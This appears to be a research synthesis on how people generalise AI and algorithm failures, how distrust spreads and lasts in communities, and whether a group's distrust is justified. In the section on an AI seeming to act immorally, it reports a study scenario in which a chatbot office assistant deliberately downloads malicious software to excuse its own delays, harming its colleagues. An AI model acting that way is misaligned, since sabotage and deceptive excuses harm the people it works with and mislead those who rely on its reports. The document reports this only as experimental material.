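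Piotr expects his hospital's program to fail because another program did. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 experiments on this reaction, with 3,724 participants in total. Participants generalised one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalised one person's failure to other people.

In one experiment, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who had received 56 hours of home care a week. The state recalculated her needs and cut this to 32 hours without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

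The table gives average ratings from this and six other experiments. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Failure that participants read about | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care, Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Welfare payments, UK (nationally representative US sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
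| False fraud accusations (technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits (parents) | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Most of these effects are modest. With a d of 0.35, a randomly chosen participant who had read about an algorithm would have roughly a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant who had read about a person.

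Reading about an algorithm's failure also made participants less willing to apply for benefits that an algorithm would calculate. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), parents averaged 3.97 after the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after a person's failure. The effect was smaller for disability benefits (3.15 against 2.63). Even after the algorithm's failure, the averages were on the "likely" side of the scale, so most people who needed the money would probably still apply. In the police experiment, the algorithm's failure also lowered trust in a second police department that used an algorithm.

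Longoni and colleagues explain these results with outgroup homogeneity, the finding that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. If people regard algorithms as an outgroup, they may assume that what is true of one is true of the rest. In the experiment on unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other (5.60 out of 7) than people doing the same work (4.46), and these ratings statistically accounted for most of the difference in their predictions. But participants rated similarity after making their predictions, so some may have called algorithms similar to justify what they had just said.

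A later experiment provides better evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. When participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common, they expected another algorithm to fail about as often as another person (4.64 against 4.45). Without this information, the ratings were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. However, the description was unusually forceful. It even said the algorithms would be hard to group together, which comes close to telling participants not to generalise.

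The effect also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. Participants then rated the chance of a wrong calculation at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. They may have been judging the person rather than the algorithm. The result also doesn't show that a person would catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Discomfort with new technology made the effect stronger. Participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms had no detectable effect on how far they generalised, and the technology workers generalised about as much as a representative sample of Americans.

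Everyone in the experiments in the table read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the news and how much from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. In some experiments, Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, and the effect remained. The effect disappeared when algorithms seemed different, which also counts against a general dislike of them. Still, neither result measures how much the bad news changed participants' views.

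One clerk is also an odd comparison for a program that may process a whole state's claims. People may blame a program's error on a bad decision by its designers or the state, but think a clerk who made the same error was just tired. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this by including a brand as a third comparison. Participants thought another brand was about as likely to fail as another person (4.21 against 4.46, a difference that could be due to chance), and that both were less likely to fail than another algorithm (5.14).

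### When an AI seems to act immorally

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examined bad behaviour rather than mistakes. Participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted colleagues' work and got many of them scolded. In the comparison version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

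In a first experiment, 720 people rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human personal assistants, were to do various immoral things. In a second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs in general and humans in general. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more immoral behaviour.

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
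|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, spillover occurred for both chatbots and human assistants, with no significant difference between them. In the second, one AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general, but one human's sabotage hardly affected their view of humans in general. The difference between AIs and humans accounted for about 4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Participants also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern after the sabotage.

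Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to how much opinions changed. Even after Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general, because they had started with a better opinion of AIs.

The result may also have less to do with AI than with familiarity. Most adults have known hundreds of people, so one more dishonest office worker adds almost nothing to what they know about humanity. They know far fewer AI systems, so they learn more from each one. In the Bayesian terms used for the Tuskegee disclosure, they have seen fewer earlier signals that could outweigh a bad one. The first experiment fits this explanation, because people did generalise about personal assistants, whom they presumably know less about than humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike, but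 they didn't test either explanation.

### Whether people think AI can learn from mistakes

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in four experiments that people generalise AI errors more widely than comparable human errors. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, however, they attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. A review of research on health care, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, cites two studies in which patients thought humans could learn from mistakes in a way AI systems couldn't.

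This belief explains well why someone would expect the same program to fail again. If a nurse gives Piotr the wrong dose, he may expect her to be more careful next time, but he might not expect this of a program. The belief explains less well why he would then distrust a different program that has made no mistake. He would also have to assume that the other program started with a similar fault, which relies on the earlier idea that AI systems are alike. The two explanations may therefore work together.

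The best way to reassure people may depend on which of these beliefs they hold. If Piotr thinks that all programs are alike, it should help to tell him that his hospital's program comes from another company and works differently. If he thinks that programs never improve, it should help more to tell him how developers corrected the faulty one. To measure how much each belief contributes to distrust, researchers could give some participants the first piece of information, some the second, some both and some neither.

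Anger is a less likely explanation. *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, by Qin, Zhou and Zhong, found in an experiment with 250 people that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether or not the errors were serious. People can apparently be angrier about a human error and still draw wider conclusions from an AI error.

These studies all used short invented or adapted scenarios that participants read online. Most of Longoni and colleagues' participants and all of Manoli and colleagues' answered in a single short session, and nobody lost money or care. In ordinary life, people hear about many AI failures and may use several AI systems every week. Repeated bad news could make them distrust AI more, or experience with different systems could teach them that some are better than others. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show which is more common.

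The experiments also concern individual judgments, not group distrust. Participants estimated whether another algorithm would make mistakes, but did not say whether they expected it to treat people like themselves worse than others. Sagal read that the heating-grant program had wrongly accused another Somali woman. She could generalise both from that program to others and from that woman to herself. It would be useful to know whether she then expects other programs to be inaccurate for everyone or unfair to Somalis in particular.

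### When it makes sense to generalise

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people may be wrong to generalise from one agency's algorithm to another's, because agencies use different contractors or build their own systems. But agencies can buy the same program. Suppose Nadia thinks that 10% of the programs that calculate disability benefits have a serious fault, and then learns that a neighbouring state's program has one. If there is a 40% chance that her own state bought the same program, she should now think there is a 46% chance that hers is faulty (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1). If the chance of a shared program is only 5%, the chance that hers is faulty is about 15%.

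Many institutions do sometimes use the same program. Obermeyer and colleagues found a biased algorithm at one large US hospital, and Andscape reported that it was also used for 70 million patients nationwide. Somebody who read about that hospital and became wary of the program at her own hospital could easily have been right. Longoni and colleagues describe how the electronics chain Best Buy hired a company whose algorithm scored shoppers and wrongly banned many of them from returning goods. A shopper would have good reason to be wary of another chain that hired the same company, even if that chain's staff had always been helpful.

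Two programs can also share a fault even when different companies wrote them. Developers may train them on the same records, which contain few people from some group, or use the same shortcut, such as predicting a patient's costs instead of how ill she is. Nadia's calculation would then understate the risk, because she assumes a different program is no more likely than usual to be faulty.

Even when two AI systems use the same model, a failure in one may reveal little about the other. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which people could predict a human's performance on one task from another task, but did poorly when they tried this with a language model. It also mentions research in which GPT-4 did well at some tasks and badly at others that seemed similar. If a benefits office and a homework helper used the same language model, a mistake in a pupil's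 essay would be weak evidence about how the model handles benefits claims, much weaker than a failure on another office's claims.

Dora's reasoning is about the hospital rather than the software. The hospital chose the program, and its staff decide whether to check the results and what to tell patients after a mistake. How they treated her sister is some evidence of how they will handle these decisions, but almost none of whether the program can recognise a tumour.

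Patients and benefit claimants usually can't find out which company supplied a program or what data its developers used. If hospitals published this information, a scandal over one program would probably make people more wary of hospitals that use it and less wary of the others. Piotr could then check whether his hospital uses the program that missed the tumours.

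## How distrust spreads through a community and why it lasts

Distrust spreads when more members of a community come to hold it, and persists when they still hold it after its cause has gone. Suppose tenants hear that the housing office's repair program ignored a flooded kitchen, and distrust of the program spreads to twenty more families within a month. If the office then buys a fair program and the families still distrust it five years later, their distrust has persisted. Distrust can spread without persisting, as when a rumour reaches a whole estate but fades within months, or persist without spreading, as when a family keeps a grievance for three generations but convinces nobody else.

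### How people hear about harm

People often learn about an institution from relatives before they deal with it themselves. In *She’s Always Made Sure That We Had Black Doctors, Particularly Women Doctors*, Black college women described relatives who steered them towards Black doctors after bad experiences with others. Gina, one of the women, said her mother had made sure that every doctor she ever had was Black, and had told her it could be a matter of life and death. A woman raised this way could reach adulthood expecting harm from white doctors without ever being treated by one.

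Family stories can be out of date or partly wrong. A participant in *Building trust through collaboration*, an evaluation of a pregnancy programme in San Francisco, was cautious about a hospital because their mother had experienced racism there in the 1980s, but hoped things had changed since. Someone interviewed for *Manifestations and Lived Experiences of Structural Racism* had grown up hearing that people without insurance can't go to the doctor, but now thought this was "not fully true".

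Churches, mosques and community radio reach people who don't follow the national news, and the speaker is often somebody they already trust. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) retells the story of Hamid Aziz, a father in Pakistan whose village cleric announced over a loudspeaker that the polio vaccine was bad for children. Aziz therefore did not have his sons vaccinated, and polio later paralysed one of them.

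Online groups connect strangers who share a problem. *Medical Mistrust in Online Cancer Communities* (von Bubnoff, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 101,963 posts from ten Reddit cancer forums. The model found mistrust of medicine in 18.8% of them and trust in 9.1%. Those shares are rough, because the model missed about a third of the posts that human raters counted as mistrustful. They also don't show whether reading such posts makes anyone more mistrustful, since someone whose doctor has dismissed her symptoms may look for a forum where others describe the same experience.

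News reports reach people who know none of the victims, and advocacy groups can keep a case in public view after reporters have stopped covering it. Both can mislead, but they also expose hidden harm. In *Key Contextual Factors Involved with Participation in Medical and Genomic Screening*, many Black participants said they didn't personally experience racism in medical care, yet they knew that some medical devices work less well on darker skin.

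Risk researchers call the combined effect of these channels the "social amplification of risk". This framework, introduced by Roger Kasperson and colleagues in 1988, holds that the consequences of a harmful event depend on both the harm itself and how people pass on and interpret news of it. Suppose a radio host picks up the newspaper story about the Somali mother whom the heating-grant program wrongly accused, and listeners stop applying for grants. The fall in applications then becomes another story. The same process can also make an event seem smaller than it was, for instance if the only reporter who knows about it leaves town.

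The framework is better at describing such chains than at judging them, because whether people overreacted depends on how much weight the scandal deserved.

### Hearing about one event several times

Some amplification happens because people count the same case twice. The newspaper story, a signal with an accuracy of 0.8, lowered Sagal's belief that the heating-grant program is mostly fair from 0.70 to 0.37. Suppose her aunt then tells her about a woman whom the program accused of fraud. She is the woman in the newspaper story, but the aunt doesn't know her name, so Sagal thinks there have been two cases.

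A bad report is four times as likely if the program is mostly unfair (probability 0.8) than if it is fair (0.2), so each bad report that Sagal counts divides the odds that the program is fair by four.

| Times Sagal counts the event | Odds that the program is mostly fair | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 7 to 12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 7 to 48 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 7 to 192 | 0.04 |

If there really had been two women, 0.13 would be the right answer. Sagal's only mistake is treating two tellings as independent.

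Repeated good news can mislead people in the same way, so retelling makes a community too distrustful only if people repeat bad stories more than good ones. They may well do so, because a grant arriving as expected is hardly worth mentioning. Suppose Sagal hears about one success once and about one failure three times. If she counts each event once, the two cancel out and leave her at 0.70, but if she counts every telling as a separate event, she falls to 0.13.

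In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who learned about an AI system from their own experience and from each other. In some runs, each source counted only once ("source tagging"). This hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers without checking, because the experiences they shared were a fair sample of what had happened to them. Talking to each other made people agree more without changing their average view. The average could shift when people passed on opinions instead of experiences and the best-connected people held unusual opinions. The simulation studied overreliance, but the reasoning should also apply to excessive distrust.

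Listeners can protect themselves by asking who was harmed and when. Newspapers make this easier when they name victims, though victims may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### A model of trust and controversy

Two mathematical models from 2026 describe spread through whole networks. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, ask when a controversy over AI in public services dies down and when it keeps growing. In their model, trust and controversy affect each other at every step:

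T(t+1) = A·W·T(t) + (I − A)·T(1) + B·S(t)

H(t+1) = γ·H(t) + α·T(t) + β·S(t), with S(t+1) = μ + H(t+1)

- T is each person's trust in the public use of AI, and T(1) is the trust they started with.
- W records who listens to whom, and A how far each person lets others sway them. I is the identity matrix, so I − A is the pull of their original view.
- S is how much controversy each person perceives. B is negative, so controversy lowers trust.
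- H is the remembered controversy, of which a share γ survives each step. β is how much new controversy the current controversy causes, α is the effect of trust on controversy, and μ is the background level.

In the first equation, a person's trust is a mixture of her neighbours' trust and her own original trust, minus the effect of the controversy she perceives. In the second, existing controversy and memory both generate more controversy.

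Lai and colleagues prove that every disturbance eventually dies out if the largest eigenvalue of the combined system is below 1 in size. An eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks at each step. In their simulations, this condition is nearly equivalent to γ + β < 1. If γ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, about 90% of a disturbance remains after one step and roughly a third after ten. If β is 0.6 instead, the disturbance grows by about 10% per step and is 2.6 times its original size after ten.

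This condition includes neither the size of the scandal nor the starting level of trust, so controversies could keep growing among a public that trusts AI highly and fade among a sceptical one. Fading isn't necessarily good because, as Lai and colleagues point out, people may have stopped complaining without getting any redress.

They also simulated two groups of people who mostly listened to their own members. Average trust in the two groups stayed about 0.11 apart on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with about 0.01 in a randomly mixed network. The point at which controversies began to grow was nearly the same in both networks.

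Lai and colleagues assume that higher trust increases controversy because people pay more attention to failures of something they trusted. A fall in trust therefore calms the controversy a little. But distrustful people may also look harder for faults and report more of them. If that effect were stronger, α, the effect of trust on controversy, would be negative. Distrust and controversy would then reinforce each other, and the model would be less stable than the published results suggest.

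### A model of whom people listen to

In Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026), in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, trust and distrust are ties between people, and the question is whose beliefs get through. Each tie has a degree of trust τ and a degree of distrust δ, both from 0 to 1, and from these come two further numbers:

net trust = τ − δ

contradiction = τ + δ − 1

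A neighbour influences someone only if net trust is above one threshold and contradiction is below another. Each person's belief then moves towards those of her influential neighbours, at a rate found by subtracting her belief from each of theirs and adding the results.

Suppose Halima listens to people if net trust is above 0.1 and contradiction is below 0.3.

| Person | Trust | Distrust | Net trust | Contradiction | Influences Halima? |
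|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Her caseworker | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |
| A neighbour she barely knows | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Yes |

Halima has the same net trust in the caseworker and the neighbour, but her feelings about the caseworker conflict too much for her to take his word. If he tells her that the new repair program is fair, his message has no effect.

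In the simulations, everyone ended up with the same belief when people had enough influential neighbours. When they had too few, separate groups kept different beliefs, or nobody changed their mind. Agreement was harder to reach when people had fewer acquaintances. It was also harder when trust and distrust were more strongly opposed, because fewer ties then met both conditions.

In the simulations, giving extreme beliefs to well-connected people, such as pastors, changed what a community agreed on only if people also trusted them more. It didn't affect whether the community reached agreement. With some thresholds, the final belief even moved away from the well-connected people's beliefs, because more people with few connections met the conditions.

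Khanjanianpak and Lin show how the supply of influential ties determines agreement if ties never change and beliefs come only from other people, not from experiences such as having a repair request refused. Neither their model nor the one by Lai and colleagues shows how real communities behave. Lai and colleagues haven't fitted their numbers to data and simulated only five to ten people at a time, while Khanjanianpak and Lin drew the trust between their simulated people at random.

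### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

Real events show more about which channels spread distrust. On 11 July 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign to look for Osama bin Laden. A Pakistani doctor working for the agency had hired health workers, who didn't know the campaign's purpose, to give hepatitis B vaccines in the city of Abbottabad. The CIA hoped to get DNA from children in the compound where it thought bin Laden was hiding. The Pakistani Taliban then intensified its propaganda against vaccines. It called health workers spies, which the news had made believable, and falsely claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

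Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann studied 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They expected more parents to hear and believe the Taliban in districts where that support was higher. They counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card.

For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points. The share fell by 5.4 points for the measles vaccine and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. These declines are 12% to 20% of the average rates. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation, nearly doubling the average.

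Parents seem to have refused the vaccines rather than lacked access to them. Vaccination drives didn't become rarer in districts with more Islamist support, and parents there also took sick children to formal doctors less often. Polio vaccination fell by about 3 percentage points more among girls than among boys. This fits the rumour about sterilisation, which often concerned girls, whereas a shortage of vaccinators would probably have affected boys and girls about equally.

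The decline was concentrated in districts where many people didn't trust or follow mainstream media. People there relied more on religious leaders and word of mouth. Since the mainstream press had covered the ruse widely, the news alone probably didn't cause most of the decline. However, the data on media habits come from a 2013 survey, and the scandal could have changed those habits by then. The comparison also measures only differences between districts, so it would miss a slight increase in wariness shared by every parent in Pakistan.

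The effect weakened among children born after mid-2012. Around then, vaccination teams began to involve religious leaders who supported the vaccine, though the timing doesn't prove that this caused the weakening.

### Half a century after the injections

In Central Africa, distrust of medicine appears to have lasted far longer. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent mobile teams through what are now Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Republic of Congo and Gabon to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease carried by tsetse flies. The teams forced villagers to be examined and injected. The drugs were of doubtful value and could cause blindness, gangrene or death.

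*The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) uses three decades of military records to measure how often the teams visited each area, and compares this with modern health surveys. Most people in those surveys would have been too young to remember the teams. The table shows the estimated effect of 15 years of visits, the average for an area.

| Outcome today | Simple comparison | Using soil to predict visits |
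|---|---|---|
| Share of nine childhood vaccines received (average about half) | −5.8 percentage points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Refusal of a free blood test (average 4.8%) | +5.4 percentage points | +8.2 percentage points |

The estimates for refusals can't be exactly right, because taken literally they imply fewer than zero refusals in a typical area without any visits. They are better evidence that refusals rose than of how much they rose.

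The second column addresses the possibility that the teams chose areas that were already different. Lowes and Montero used a measure that affected visits but shouldn't otherwise affect trust in medicine: how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet. People soak cassava in water before eating it, which exposes them to tsetse flies, and colonial doctors had noticed more sleeping sickness where it grew. As a check, Lowes and Montero compared areas near the old border between French and British Cameroon. The French campaigns never went to the British side, and the soil predicted vaccination and refusals only on the French side.

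The distrust seems specific to medicine. People from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and the courts about as much as others did. The World Bank's health projects received lower ratings in these areas, while its other projects did not.

### Avoidance

Distrust can outlast its cause because people who stay away from an institution stop learning about it. Suppose 100 people have a belief of 0.70 that the heating-grant program is mostly fair, as Sagal did before the newspaper story, and apply every winter as long as this belief stays above 0.50. Suppose also that they are right, and the program treats 80% of applications properly. After the first winter, the 20 who had a bad experience drop to 0.37 and stop applying. A few more stop later after a run of bad experiences, which brings the total to about 25 in the long run. None of the 25 will find out from their own experience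 that the program was fair.

If the program were mostly unfair, lucky applicants would keep applying for a while, but eventually everyone would stop. So in this example, experience corrects mistaken trust but not mistaken distrust. The 25 could still learn from neighbours who get the grant every year, but that works less well where most people have stopped applying, because few have recent good experiences to share.

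Lowes and Montero found signs of avoidance in Cameroon and Gabon, where people from heavily visited areas were more likely to report no contact with the health sector, although they didn't report worse access to clinics. In *Understanding Barriers to Surgical Care*, Black Americans with a hand condition said that some people in their community avoid doctors to protect themselves from exploitation. Avoidance does protect people from dangerous doctors, but it also keeps them from finding out when doctors are safe.

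Minority groups may also follow medical advice more than their reputation for mistrust suggests. Wang, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 221 Americans online for *Medical mistrust in racial minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024). Respondents who were non-white or not heterosexual reported taking 8.5 protective measures on average, compared with 7.5 among the rest. Trust in government and experts didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the survey is only weak evidence that people can distrust the authorities and still do what they recommend.

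Avoidance probably explains less about distrust of AI than about distrust of medicine, because people often can't avoid AI systems. For example, a family that needs its rent allowance has to deal with whatever program the city uses.

### Collective memory

Distrust can also last because a community remembers past harm. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, included such memories in a simulation of AI-assisted diagnosis. Their system-dynamics model tracks "stocks", which are quantities that build up and drain over time. One stock is the community's memory of successful treatment, and another is its memory of deaths that people blame on poor care. Trust is a separate stock that rises or falls with the share of good experiences in memory.

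Good memories normally last five years in the model, and memories of deaths last twice as long. Suppose a community starts with equal amounts of both, nothing new happens, and each kind fades at a constant rate. After ten years, 14% of the good memories and 37% of the memories of deaths are left. The share of good memories has dropped from 50% to about 27%, which lowers trust even without any new harm. Avoiding doctors makes this worse because it prevents new good memories from forming.

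The model's five- and ten-year figures aren't measurements. Three organisers and eight participants, who met through a conference on data and Black communities, developed the model in video calls. The idea that deaths stay in memory longer came from the participants' own experience. They also agreed that a white American who knew about Tuskegee wouldn't consider it when deciding whether to trust a doctor, so the model starts Black Americans with more memories of deaths.

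Lowes and Montero's data offer some evidence that parents pass on distrust more than neighbours do. In Cameroon, people were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to refuse a blood test if the colonial teams had visited their own ethnic group every year. If the teams had instead visited the other ethnic groups who now live around them, the increase was 3 to 6 points. But the comparison is based on only 25 ethnic groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

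In Kuhlberg and colleagues' simulation, distrust also helped to hide errors. The diagnostic algorithm was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, but it seemed more accurate for them. Patients with little trust in medicine were less likely to come back after a missed diagnosis, so nobody discovered the mistake. When developers collected new data for each group only until the algorithm seemed accurate enough for that group, they stopped sooner for Black patients. Distrust lasts here partly because the people who could fix the errors that cause it never learn about them.

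### Continuing mistreatment

Distrust that seems inherited may also be a response to the present. If hospitals still dismiss patients' symptoms, each generation has its own reasons to be suspicious. Shukla and colleagues describe such dismissal as a significant cause of why medical mistrust develops and persists. In the cancer forums that von Bubnoff and colleagues studied, 42.7% of mistrustful posts were mainly about doctors disregarding patients' concerns, and another 25.4% were about apparent incompetence. Nearly three-quarters were directed at health professionals, and only 2.4% at medical science.

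Medical researchers disagree about whether the Tuskegee study or everyday experience matters more for mistrust among Black Americans today. Alsan and Wanamaker's finding that mistrust was higher near Tuskegee supports the historical explanation, though it is disputed. People still mention the Tuskegee study. A participant in *Understanding Barriers to Surgical Care* who was afraid of being used for experiments said, "They still talk about the Tuskegee thing." The same participant also thought that Black patients get less assertive treatment now.

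Interviews can exaggerate the importance of Tuskegee. *They don't care to study it* interviewed people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and their caregivers. The interviewers used the Tuskegee study to introduce the topic, so it isn't surprising that participants talked about it, though they also brought up other historical and recent events. On the cancer forums, people wrote mostly about their own care, which suggests that Tuskegee matters less, but the analysis doesn't separate Black patients from anyone else.

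The two explanations may be hard to separate because each strengthens the other. A white patient whose doctor cuts her off might think he is in a hurry, while a Black patient who grew up with stories about Tuskegee might see the same rudeness as part of a pattern. The rudeness would in turn make the stories more believable. If so, the history and the rudeness would each cause less mistrust alone, and there may be no single answer to which matters more.

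### Distrust of AI over time

A limited search found no study that follows distrust of AI through a real community over time. The closest is *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a study of 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample, and language models classified the rest. Trust and distrust were nearly balanced throughout, with trust slightly ahead, and both shifted around major model releases.

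Most of this distrust resembles the forty separate grievances on the Northfield estate. The most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting AI was their own experience with it, and a typical complaint was that GPT-4 had suddenly stopped following instructions. Pessianzadeh and colleagues didn't follow the same people from month to month, so a change in the balance between trust and distrust could mean that users changed their minds or that different users were posting.

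Researchers could learn more by questioning the same tenants on Halima's estate every six months after the office replaces its repair program. If avoidance keeps distrust going, tenants who have to report repairs should change their minds well before those who fix things themselves. If memory keeps it going, distrust should fade slowly in both groups, and slowest in families that keep telling the old stories. The researchers would also need the office's records of waiting times, because if Somali tenants still wait longer than everyone else, the cause of their distrust is still present.

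## Whether a group's distrust of AI is justified

Sagal gave up on the heating grant after she read that the city's program had wrongly accused another Somali woman of fraud. Someone who asks whether her distrust is justified could mean any of three questions:

- Is it accurate? In other words, would the program, or the office behind it, really fail or harm people like her?
- Is it reasonable, given the evidence she has?
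- Does it serve her interests?

Distrust can be accurate, reasonable or helpful without being all three. Suppose the program treats 80% of applications from Somali residents properly. Sagal's distrust is then inaccurate, but it is reasonable because she drew a sensible conclusion from the only news she had. It still leaves her without the grant. Viktor, in another city, distrusts a program that really is unfair, but only because he heard in a video that computers can't handle odd numbers. His distrust is accurate but unreasonable. Marta has good evidence that her city's program confuses people who share a name, and she is right. But if her distrust led her to stop claiming her rent allowance, she could lose her flat.

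Marta could instead keep claiming and save a copy of every letter, so whether distrust serves her interests depends largely on what she does about it. Even when trust would benefit people, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may be unable to will themselves to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness. Telling Sagal that she would be warmer if she trusted the program gives her no reason to think it is fair.

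The same questions apply to trust. The men in the Tuskegee study trusted it reasonably but inaccurately, and their trust did them great harm.

A group's distrust can be accurate in one respect and mistaken in another. If the repair program made every tenant wait equally long, Halima would be right to expect a long wait but wrong to think that Somali families wait longer than others.

### The argument from unequal vulnerability

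Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, argue that marginalised people can have good reasons to distrust an AI system even if experts have certified it as trustworthy. The core of their argument has four premises:

1. Trusting a system means accepting vulnerability to it, because the trust may turn out to be misplaced.
2. People with fewer resources lose more when that happens.
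3. AI systems harm marginalised groups more than other people.
4. Someone who would lose more can reasonably ask for more evidence before taking the risk.

Members of these groups may therefore reasonably demand more evidence than others before they trust the same system. Two people could see the same test results and decide differently without either making a mistake.

Suppose a city lets people choose whether a program or a clerk decides on their rent allowance. The program decides the same day, while the clerk takes a month but makes no mistakes. The program wrongly stops 5% of payments, and this rate is the same for everyone. A correct same-day decision is worth €100 to both Erik and Marta. Erik has savings, so a wrong decision would cost him only €300 in wasted time. Marta has none, so the same mistake would make her miss her rent and have to move, which would cost her €5,000.

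If p is the error rate, G the gain from a correct decision and L the loss from a wrong one, choosing the program is worthwhile when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, when p is below G / (G + L).

| | Erik | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the program is right | €100 | €100 |
| Loss if it is wrong | €300 | €5,000 |
| Average result at a 5% error rate | +€80 | −€155 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 25% | about 2% |
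| Correct test decisions in a row needed | 11 | 152 |

The last row shows how many test cases the program would have to pass without a mistake to make it unlikely (less than a 5% chance) that its error rate is at or above that person's limit. A trial with 100 correct decisions out of 100 should satisfy Erik, but Marta could reasonably ask the city to continue testing.

The result depends on the alternative, however. If Marta couldn't pay her rent while the clerk considered her case, a quick correct decision might be worth €2,000 to her, which would raise her limit to about 29%, higher than Erik's. People with few resources can lose more than others by refusing a system, as well as by trusting it. Knowles and colleagues mention that trusting brings benefits and lets people find out whether their trust was well placed, but they concentrate on the losses. Their argument is strongest when people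 have a decent alternative, or when a system mainly takes things away. A fraud detector, for example, does little for an honest claimant, however accurate it is.

Many people also have no choice about using an AI system. Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann between a risk, which a person chooses to take, and a danger, which others impose on her. When an office takes the risk of adopting a program, a claimant who has to use it faces a danger. She is vulnerable to the program whether or not she trusts it. Trusting it would make her more vulnerable only if it made her less careful, such as by leading her to stop checking her payments.

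The benefits scandals and wrongful arrests support the third premise, which concerns who is harmed, and Knowles and colleagues suggest why such harm persists. The sociologist Herbert Gans argued in 1994 that calling poor people undeserving is useful to others, for instance by giving them someone to blame for social problems. Knowles and colleagues think that AI makes such labels look objective. One of their examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government databases for possible benefit fraud. It targeted deprived neighbourhoods, so it was less likely to detect people who committed the same fraud in wealthy districts.

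Not every AI system harms marginalised groups more than other people, and an overall error rate can't show whether a particular one does. Suppose a program makes mistakes in 1% of cases, which is below Marta's limit of 2%. If a tenth of claimants belong to her ethnic group, the rate could be 5.5% for them and 0.5% for everyone else, so she would need the figure for her own group.

In the example of Erik and Marta, too, Marta has a good reason not to use the program, but it doesn't justify distrust. Both expect the program to be right 95% of the time. A failure would have serious consequences for Marta, but that doesn't make a failure more likely. To justify distrust, she would need a reason to expect that the program or the office will fail or harm her, such as a high error rate for her group.

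Indifference would be another reason for distrust. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz notes in *Trust and Distrust* that if you think someone doesn't care how vulnerable you are, you will distrust them in many areas. Suppose the office knows that a wrong decision makes people without savings lose their homes, and introduces the program anyway without a quick way to correct mistakes. Marta would then have some evidence that the office cares little about what happens to her. Knowles and colleagues go further and say that experience of callous institutions is reason enough to distrust the AI they use, even for someone no AI has harmed. But as in Dora's case, such experience is better evidence about the institution than about its software.

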